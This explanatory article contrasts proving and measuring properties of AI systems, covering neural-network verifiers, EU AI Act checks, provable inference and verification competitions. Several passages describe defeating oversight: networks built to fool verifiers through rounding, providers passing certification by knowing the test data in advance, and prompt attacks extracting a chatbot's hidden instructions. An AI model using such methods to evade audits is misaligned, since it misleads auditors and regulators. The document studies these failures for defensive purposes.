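# What can be proved about AI systems and what can only be measured

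## What is the difference between proving a property and measuring it?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input in some set. Testing means running the program on some inputs and examining the outputs. Engineers were debating the merits of each in the 1960s, and they now apply both to AI systems. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numbers come from training on data rather than from a programmer. When a company or a regulator calls such a system safe, fair or robust, the claim may rest on a proof, a test of a few thousand cases, or a check that a document exists.

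A toy example helps to keep these apart. A lender has a program that reads two numbers from each application, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. The form accepts incomes from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100. The program computes

score = income − 2 × debt

and approves the loan if the score is 20 or more. Someone with an income of 90 and a debt of 30 scores 30 and gets the loan.

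A property is a statement about a system that is either true or false. "The program never approves an applicant whose debt exceeds their income" is one, and it has the form

for every input x in the set S, P(x) holds

where S contains every application the form accepts and P is the condition in question. A rate has a different form:

the probability that P(x) fails, when x comes from the distribution D, is r

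Here D is the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of application arrives, and r is the failure rate, which is defined only for a specified D. The universal statement doesn't depend on how often each kind of application arrives.

### A proof and a counterexample

The property about debt and income has a short proof. If an applicant's debt is greater than their income, then twice the debt is more than twice the income, so the score is lower than income − 2 × income, or −income. Income is never negative, so the score is below zero. The program approves only scores of 20 or more, so it doesn't approve the applicant. The proof covers every possible applicant with more debt than income, and it doesn't require running the program.

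Before a machine can try to prove a property, somebody has to write it as a specification, a version precise enough for the machine to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, which has a pre-condition on the inputs (for example, debt exceeds income) and a post-condition on the output (the score is below 20). A tool in the competition then reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is undecided.

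Suppose the lender's compliance officer wants a stricter property, that the program never approves anyone with a debt above 50. An applicant with an income of 130 and a debt of 51 scores 28 and gets the loan. That application is a counterexample, an input on which the property fails, and it disproves the universal claim no matter how many other applications satisfy the property. A counterexample is also easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program on it. The competition's rules rely on this. When two tools disagree and nobody knows the right answer, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation. It must supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on that input themselves.

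Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that once a counterexample is found, the yes-or-no answer gives no idea how robust a network is. They proposed estimating the probability of a violation under a stated input distribution. For the loan program, simple geometry gives that probability exactly. The property fails for applicants with a debt above 50 and an income of at least 20 plus twice the debt, all of whom earn more than 120. If every combination of income and debt is equally likely, they make up 8 percent of applications. If no applicant earns more than 120, the failure rate is zero, even though the property is still false.

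This gap bothered people long before neural networks became important. At NATO's 1969 conference on software engineering, Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory described an attempted proof that had exposed a compiler error missed by both the compiler's writers and product testing. Another participant asked how often such obscure errors occurred in practice. "Nobody knows how often these cases turn up; that is just the point," Lucas replied. He still thought the proof was worthwhile, because repairing the bug for even one affected user would cost more.

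### Why passed tests don't add up to a proof

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every one to be right.

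Engineers who treat the circuit as a black box can only test a sample of its inputs, and they may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" His solution was to reason from the circuit's structure, just as the proof above used the loan formula.

Taken literally, Dijkstra's claim is a little too strong. The software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that when a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. If the lender's form took only whole thousands, there would be 201 × 101 = 20,301 possible applications, and a laptop could test them all in a moment. Dijkstra's real objection is to the number of possible inputs, which quickly becomes too large to test. A form with thirty fields and ten possible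 answers to each allows 10^30 different applications.

The mistake Dijkstra warned against is still common in work on neural networks. A researcher runs an automated search for inputs that break the network, finds none, and concludes that none exist. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats this as a plain error of logic, because a failed search for one bad input is not a proof about all inputs.

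### When a verifier can be trusted

A verifier is a program too, and it can give a wrong answer or fail to give one. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite yes or no.

A crude verifier for the loan program might work only with ranges. Applicants who owe more than they earn have incomes and debts between 0 and 100, so their scores must lie between −200 and 100. The cutoff of 20 falls inside that range, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true, which makes it sound but incomplete. It could prove the property by dividing the ranges into squares ten units wide and checking each one separately. The score can't exceed 10 in any square that contains such an applicant, which is below the cutoff, so the property is proved. Some verifiers for neural networks keep dividing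 the ranges in a similar way until they reach an answer, though the computing time can grow very fast with the size of the network.

Definitions of completeness vary between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that always answers "true" would qualify. They point out that a search for bad inputs would also qualify if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, provided it searches the network as actually deployed. Neither is sound. Soundness matters more for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

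Even a sound verifier proves a property of a mathematical object, which may differ slightly from the program running on the server. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change a result. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that behave well in theory but misbehave under particular hardware or software conditions, and these networks fooled every verifier the team tested.

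### Four kinds of claim

Claims about the loan program, and about AI systems generally, come in four kinds:

1. A definite fact about a file or record. "The settings file on the server has the cutoff at 20." A binary check settles this: it tests one definite fact, returns pass or fail, and involves no sampling.
2. A property proved for all inputs. "The program refuses everyone whose debt exceeds their income."
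3. A proved bound on a probability. "If all combinations of income and debt are equally likely, the program approves an applicant with a debt above 50 between 7 and 9 percent of the time."
4. A rate estimated from samples. "In 1,000 applications from last year, the program approved 12 people with debts above 50."

The proved bound concerns a probability but doesn't rest on a sample. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, show how to compute one for a neural network. Their algorithm starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability that the property holds. It divides the input space into boxes and uses ordinary verification methods to find boxes where the property always holds and boxes where it always fails. The total probability of the first group is the new lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability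 of the second group is the new upper bound. The algorithm then divides the undecided boxes again, which brings the two bounds closer together.

For the loan program, dividing the debts into strips ten units wide shows that the failure rate is between 6 and 10 percent. Strips five units wide narrow the range to between 7 and 9 percent. The range always contains the true rate, which is 8 percent.

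Boetius and colleagues intend their method for uses such as lending, where it can prove that a network approves a disadvantaged group at no less than 0.8 times the rate of an advantaged one. They distinguish sound methods like theirs from "probably sound" ones, which give a valid proof only with some preset probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also computes a guaranteed range. The method draws samples only to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and so decide where to cut the input space.

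The guarantee applies only to the stated distribution, though. If real applicants aren't spread evenly across the possible answers on the form, the proved figure of 8 percent may not hold for them.

A lender rarely has a formula that describes its applicants, but it does have their applications. If it draws 1,000 of last year's applications at random and the program fails on 12, the estimated failure rate is 1.2 percent. The lender doesn't need to know how the program works internally, so this method works just as well on a huge network that it can reach only over the internet. However, the estimate describes last year's applicants, and another sample of 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express the uncertainty from sampling with confidence bounds.

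*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the same tradeoff. Verification gives formal guarantees that testing, though widely used, can't give. But verification scales badly, and it often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a mathematical expression for them.

### What a threshold changes

Suppose the lender decides to accept a failure rate of up to 2 percent. That figure is a threshold, a value chosen for judging a measured rate. The estimate was 1.2 percent, so the program passes.

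The program now either passes or fails, as in the check on the settings file, but the evidence is still 12 applications out of 1,000. If the true rate were 2.1 percent, the program should fail, but a sample of 1,000 would still show a rate of 2 percent or less nearly half the time. The lender also chose the 2 percent limit rather than deriving it from a measurement.

Thresholds can still be useful. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a tolerable level. They doubt that a stronger guarantee is possible for a self-driving car's vision system, because a perfectly robust network is almost certainly unattainable.

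A pass or fail verdict can mislead when it is reported without its evidence. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned parts of the European Union's AI Act into 43 automatic criteria, each of which returns pass or fail. One checks whether the supplier of the underlying model has provided a machine-readable summary of its training data. Another compares the share of attacks that a system withstood with a declared threshold. When they ran 200 attacks on an advisory chatbot, 23 percent extracted its hidden instructions, and the chatbot failed. In a list of results, a missing document and an excessive rate of successful attacks would both appear only as a fail. Paul and Nandy therefore record every threshold, and the reason for it, next to the result.

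### The data nobody has seen yet

For ordinary software, computer scientists write the verification task as M ⊨ P: the model M satisfies the property P. Often they add the environment E in which the program runs, giving E, M ⊨ P. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, argued that a machine-learned model needs a further term:

D, M ⊨ P

D stands for data, both the data available for training and testing and the unseen data the model will have to work on. A learned model is meant to do well on unseen cases, so a claim that it does well has to describe those cases. A traditional proof covers all inputs. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggests that a proof about a learned model should cover data distributions, though not every conceivable one. For example, a hiring tool should be fair on future populations similar to the one its makers tested, but it doesn't need to be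 fair on an arbitrary population of invented applicants. Someone has to define what counts as similar.

If the lender had fitted the 2 in the loan program's formula to past borrowers' repayment records instead of choosing it, the proof about applicants with more debt than income would still hold, because the arithmetic is the same wherever the 2 came from. So not every property of a learned model needs a D. But the lender probably cares more about a claim like "at most 5 percent of the people we approve will default", which can't be proved from the formula because it depends on who applies next year and whether they repay.

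Wing saw that this could be circular, because the assumptions that go into D may be the same ones used to build the model. It is then unclear why we should trust them. One suggestion is to start with a description of the data small enough for a person to inspect, then refine it. Another is to check D separately with statistical tools, but the proof then depends on a measurement.

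## Which facts about an AI system can a yes-or-no check settle?

A yes-or-no check can settle a claim that concerns only a file, a setting or a past event, because the answer doesn't depend on unseen data. For example, whether the lender's settings file has the cutoff at 20 doesn't depend on who applies next year. Much of the paperwork behind AI regulation consists of facts like this.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of verifying the law's requirements into "controls", which cover documents, procedures and safeguards, and "tests", which examine how the system behaves. One control is that the system records its actions in a tamper-evident log. In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Without sampling anything, an inspector can settle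 whether logging is on and the chain is intact.

One control is whether human operators can supervise the system, which no file can settle. Another is whether anyone has conducted adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. The records can settle that, but a "yes" doesn't show how many of the attempts succeeded.

### Matching a file to its fingerprint

The usual fingerprint for a file is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single digit in the file almost certainly produces a different number. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore record the hash of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) when it tests the model, then compare it with the hash of the weights on its server, which will differ only if the weights have changed.

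A match shows only that the expected weights file is on the disk. The server could load a different file when a customer's question arrives. The weights are also only part of most products, so a chatbot's answers can change because somebody edited its instructions or replaced the documents it consults.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Whether a training run exceeded that threshold has a definite answer, but developers don't usually count the operations one by one, so they often rely on an estimate.

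One method estimates the number of operations from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At full speed throughout, they would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 35 percent of full speed, the total would be 9.1 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. At 40 percent, it would be 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

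Another method estimates training computation from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. But the AI Act's *Recital 111* also counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data. If a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

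A model trained with 10^23 operations is below the threshold on any counting method. For a model near the threshold, the result depends on the developer's records and on what counts as training. Even an exact count wouldn't establish whether the model is dangerous. The recital calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

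### Forty-three checks and one formula

The 43 criteria in Governance-as-Code mix facts about records with measurements of behavior. Paul and Nandy designed them to be checked automatically before a company deploys a generative AI system, at deployment, and while the system is in use.

A yes-or-no check can settle whether a machine-readable summary of the training data exists, though a vague or inaccurate summary could still pass. The AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to publish that summary, and a company that builds a product on the model can largely rely on it.

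The robustness criterion depends on a measurement, the share of attacks that the system withstands. The Act requires only "appropriate levels" of robustness, so Paul and Nandy calculate a threshold:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The term δ is the largest drop from that level that the company has declared tolerable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. The "max" means the higher of the two values applies.

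For example, if the provider claimed 95 percent, δ is 3 points and the floor is 90 percent, the threshold is 92 percent. A system that withstands 186 of 200 attacks scores 93 percent and passes. As with the lender's 1,000 applications, a system whose true rate is slightly below the threshold could still pass by luck.

The formula also rewards providers for claiming less, since a provider that claims only 93 percent gets a threshold of 90 percent. It therefore matters a good deal who sets the floor. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that these values currently rest on expert judgment, so they want them recorded where an assessor can dispute them.

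The framework was tried on two commercial systems. One was an advisory chatbot in the Act's high-risk category for judging creditworthiness, which answered 12,000 queries a day using a library of 84,000 documents. Lawyers and engineers had found eight problems in a manual audit, and the automated criteria detected all eight. Several were gaps in the records. For instance, nobody had logged the setting that controls how random each answer is, so the company couldn't explain why identical questions might get contradictory advice. One third of the 42,000 examples used for fine-tuning came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

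The company also rebuilt the chatbot's library every week without reassessing the system. Comparing hashes was enough to detect the first rebuild, but it couldn't show whether the answers had become worse. The team needed a fixed set of 500 questions to measure that, and the share of fabricated answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent over three rebuilds.

The robustness result is harder to follow. Besides the 23 percent of attacks that extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, 8 percent obtained advice it was supposed to refuse. Paul and Nandy report that both figures "exceeded" the threshold, although their formula sets a minimum for attacks withstood. By that measure the chatbot scored 77 and 92 percent, and both scores fail only if the threshold was above 92 percent. Readers can't recompute the threshold because the case study doesn't give the baseline, δ or the floor, even though the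 framework is meant to disclose such numbers.

The other system wrote 3,500 pieces of marketing copy a day. The criteria again gave the same result as the manual audit, which was four problems. One was a matter of fact, since the text lacked the machine-readable mark that the Act requires on AI-generated content. Another depended heavily on the choice of test, because the system's safety filter blocked 99.2 percent of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34 percent of subtly misleading claims.

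For the chatbot, the automated process took 18 hours of labor instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it had flagged. Paul and Nandy judged only two systems, though, and relied on their own reading of the Act. Agreement between the automated process and the manual audit also doesn't rule out problems that both missed.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which weights produced a particular reply, which a hash can't do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the risk that a routing service secretly substitutes another model to save money, or that an attacker tampers with the reply, and a proof of this kind can rule out both.

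The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each reply, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that output from that prompt. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that this claim is true.

To build the proof, the provider writes every step of the computation as equations between whole numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a verifier can avoid checking them all. Many of the equations set a huge sum equal to a particular value. A procedure called sumcheck checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the provider must answer with a low-degree polynomial consistent with its earlier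 answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random test almost always exposes a false one.

The randomness here comes from the verifier's questions, not from sampling loan applications, and mathematicians can calculate the chance of error in advance. For the system in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, that chance is 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, under standard assumptions about the hash function.

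Until recently, proving which AI model had produced an answer was too slow for large models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip.

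| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Tokens of the reply checked | One by default | All |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time on one processor thread or core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
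| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The proving times use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Cheaper methods include special hardware that attests to what it ran and statistical fingerprints of a model's internal activity. Xia and colleagues point out that the hardware requires trusting its manufacturer and that the fingerprints give only statistical assurance.

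The proofs also apply to a modified version of the model. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary with the order of operations, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original in only 86.3 percent of positions. If a company tests the original and then serves the whole-number version, the proof applies to a model the company didn't test.

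The checking software needs scrutiny too. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. Catching false claims depends mainly on the verifier being correct. A faulty prover might leak the weights or fail to finish, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, except with the tiny probability the protocol already allows.

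### Proving a test score

The same methods can prove the result of an evaluation. The lender could prove that the program behind its published commitment made 12 errors on a particular set of 1,000 applications, without revealing the formula.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this for language models. The auditor sees the model's architecture, the test sequences, the commitment and the claimed score, while the weights and intermediate calculations stay private. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one 512-token sequence took 131 seconds, a figure that covers only some of the model's operations, and that checking took under half a second. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of sequences, a test with 1,000 of them would take about 36 hours on one chip.

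What the auditor learns is a fact about one model and one test set S:

(number of errors on S) / (number of cases in S) ≤ t

where t is the highest error rate the auditor will accept. The auditor probably wants to know something else, namely how often the model will err on new cases from the distribution D. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how far apart the two can be. A provider that knew the test data in advance could certify a model as more than 99 percent accurate, even though it was less than 30 percent accurate on fresh cases from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as intended, and the certified statement was true.

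Proofs of fairness typically certify that the gap between two groups' approval rates is small on the test set, and a provider can prepare for that set too. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data didn't reliably expose the deception.

Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The provider can commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. The auditor can't safely reuse those cases once providers have learned them. With independent data, a passing score carries over to the distribution the data came from, within a margin of error that the auditor can calculate. The proof guarantees that nobody falsified the score, but the score is still an estimate from a sample.

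### What the proofs assume

Cryptographic proofs depend on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that nobody can perform certain calculations in a feasible time. For example, a provider that could find two models with the same commitment could pass an audit with one and serve the other. Nobody has proved that finding such a pair is infeasible for the hash functions in common use. Cryptographers believe it is infeasible because years of attacks have failed, which is the same sort of evidence as a failed search for inputs that break a neural network.

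HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard before an attack succeeded. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK in 60 hours. The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026). At a strength of 128 bits, that would cut an attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

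Nobody had deployed HAWK, and larger keys could have restored its strength, but only by giving up the efficiency that justified it. Green was most concerned that the attack only extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions from the BLAKE family, not on HAWK. An auditor who keeps their proofs on file should record which function each proof uses, because a later attack on that function could make forgeries possible.

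## How is a property of a neural network proved, and for how large a network?

Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once, even though the network will receive only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a cryptographic proof of inference covers one input and the output that a network computed from it. Verifying a whole region is possible because a neural network is a formula, like the lender's program but much longer.

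Most networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights and adds the products. Many units then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, meaning that a model's answer stays the same for every small change to one given input. Suppose a network classifies an image x₀ as a cat. For a chosen limit ε, the property is:

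for every image x whose color values all lie within ε of those in x₀, the cat score is higher than every other score

If ε is 2/255, each color value can move by up to two steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, so there are about 10^2147 allowed images, even counting only whole steps. But local robustness is easy to write down, unlike most things people want from an AI system.

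### Trying to break the property first

A verifier usually starts by looking for a counterexample. The standard search, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed image and calculates which change to each pixel would most reduce the cat score's lead. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction, moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge, and repeats. If another class overtakes "cat", the property is false and the verifier can stop.

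If the search finds nothing, the verifier computes a lower bound on the cat score's lead, a number the lead can't fall below anywhere in the region. A bound above zero proves the property, but a bound below zero leaves it undecided, because the lead's true minimum may still be above zero.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

How good the bound is depends on how the verifier computes it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each lie between −1 and 1:

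y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 − x2
z = y1 + y2

Suppose we want to prove that z is at most 3.

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, works forward through the network and keeps only a range for each number. Both y1 and y2 lie between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4. Because that range includes values above 3, the verifier must return "unknown".

The range is too wide because y1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, while y2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Once the verifier replaces y1 and y2 with separate ranges, it no longer accounts for the connection between them.

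A method called CROWN keeps the connection by working backward from the output and writing everything in terms of the inputs:

z = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 × x1

Since x1 is between −1 and 1, z is between −2 and 2. This range is exact, and it proves that z is at most 3.

The difference between interval bounds and CROWN's bounds grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two chips to save memory, and inside the split parts they had to use interval bounds instead of the ones CROWN would normally compute. With two layers of 256 units, the final bounds barely changed. With four layers they were off by as much as 5.6, and with six layers by as much as 792. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

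### Adding a ReLU

So far the example has no ReLU, which is why a single formula could describe it exactly. Now let the first unit apply one:

w = ReLU(y1) + y2

The largest value w can take is 2. Suppose we want to prove that it is at most 2.5.

CROWN can only work with straight lines, and ReLU has a bend at zero. The method therefore traps it between two lines. If the input y to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

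λ × y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u / (u − l) × (y − l)

where λ is any slope from 0 to 1. This is called a relaxation. Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is ½ × y1 + 1. Putting that line in place of the ReLU gives

w ≤ ½ × (x1 + x2) + 1 + (x1 − x2) = 1.5 × x1 − 0.5 × x2 + 1

The right-hand side has a maximum of 3, reached when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so the verifier again has to return "unknown". For these values, y1 is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 while the upper line gives 1, and this difference accounts for the whole error.

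A refinement called α-CROWN tightens the bound by adjusting the slope λ of the lower line. For example, the upper bound on ½ × y1 − ReLU(y1) is 1 with a slope of 0 or 1, but with a slope of ½ it is 0, which is exact. The adjustment doesn't help with w, because the upper bound on w uses the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem at the bend. If y1 is zero or more, ReLU(y1) is y1, so w = y1 + y2 = 2 × x1, which is at most 2. If y1 is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, so w = y2, which is also at most 2. These two cases cover every input, so w never exceeds 2.

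| Method | Upper bound on z | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 4 |
| Linear bounds | 2 | 3 |
| Linear bounds with branching | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum | 2 | 2 |

In a larger network, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and computes bounds for each. It discards any case where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. This always leads to an answer eventually, because fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a linear problem. The method is therefore complete, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases.

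Most networks don't need nearly that many. If the input to a ReLU is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, its bend doesn't matter and there is nothing to split. The difficulty depends largely on the number of "unstable" ReLUs, whose inputs could be either positive or negative. ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University made a benchmark by rewriting networks to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

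The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes the condition for each split in its bound calculation, so it can process thousands of cases together on a graphics chip (GPU) without solving a separate optimization problem for each.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Guy Katz and colleagues published an early verifier, Reluplex, in 2017. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and five outputs for the possible advisories. The ten properties they checked concern ranges of the inputs rather than small changes to one example.

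Checking four properties on every network and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. Solving one originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

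The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof uses 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The proof converts any such puzzle into a network and a property, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 1 for true and 0 for false, for instance, ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when a and b are both 0, and 0 when either is 1, so a single ReLU can detect a violation of "a or b". A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

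If the common belief is right, this result rules out a complete verifier that is guaranteed to finish quickly on every network. Because the result is about the worst case, it doesn't set a maximum network size or show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, the competition includes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026, though puzzles of that size are also easy for ordinary puzzle-solving software.

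### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and an extended track had nine others. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the others received a proportion of that. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. It solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

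That year, for the first time, some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the organizers' computer, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing an error of one millionth.

The choice mattered most for SobolBox, a tool that samples and optimizes inputs. It can report that a property holds when it has only failed to find a violation. Its errors rose from 55 to 437 when the organizers allowed the tolerance, because 382 properties it had reported as true now had accepted counterexamples. Some of those properties may still be true, since the tolerance can admit counterexamples that don't strictly violate them.

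The organizers changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on which software and hardware run the network.

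Another 2025 entrant, NNV from Vanderbilt University, could fall back on conformal prediction when a network was too large for its exact methods. Conformal prediction runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a range that should contain a new output with a stated probability. The scoring rules had no separate category for probabilistic guarantees, so a "holds" result obtained this way would earn the same 10 points as a proof for every input.

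### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. The organizers marked one of its answers as incorrect.

Second place went to vibecheck, which solved 92 percent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of its answers in the regular track was marked wrong, but that is a test result and doesn't prove that the tool is correct. When the tools report that a property holds, they don't have to supply a proof that others can check, although the organizers hope to require this eventually.

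Verifiers are difficult to test because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. One benchmark addresses this by including planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The verifier NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on the benchmark's 60 problems.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then computes linear bounds, and stops if they are too loose. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. So a simple search finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, but most of the proofs take more than one pass of linear bounds.

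### Does verification stop at a few thousand neurons?

People often claim that verification works only for networks with a few thousand neurons. That would have been a reasonable summary in 2017, when 300 units could take days. These are some results for α,β-CROWN from the 2026 competition:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
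| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

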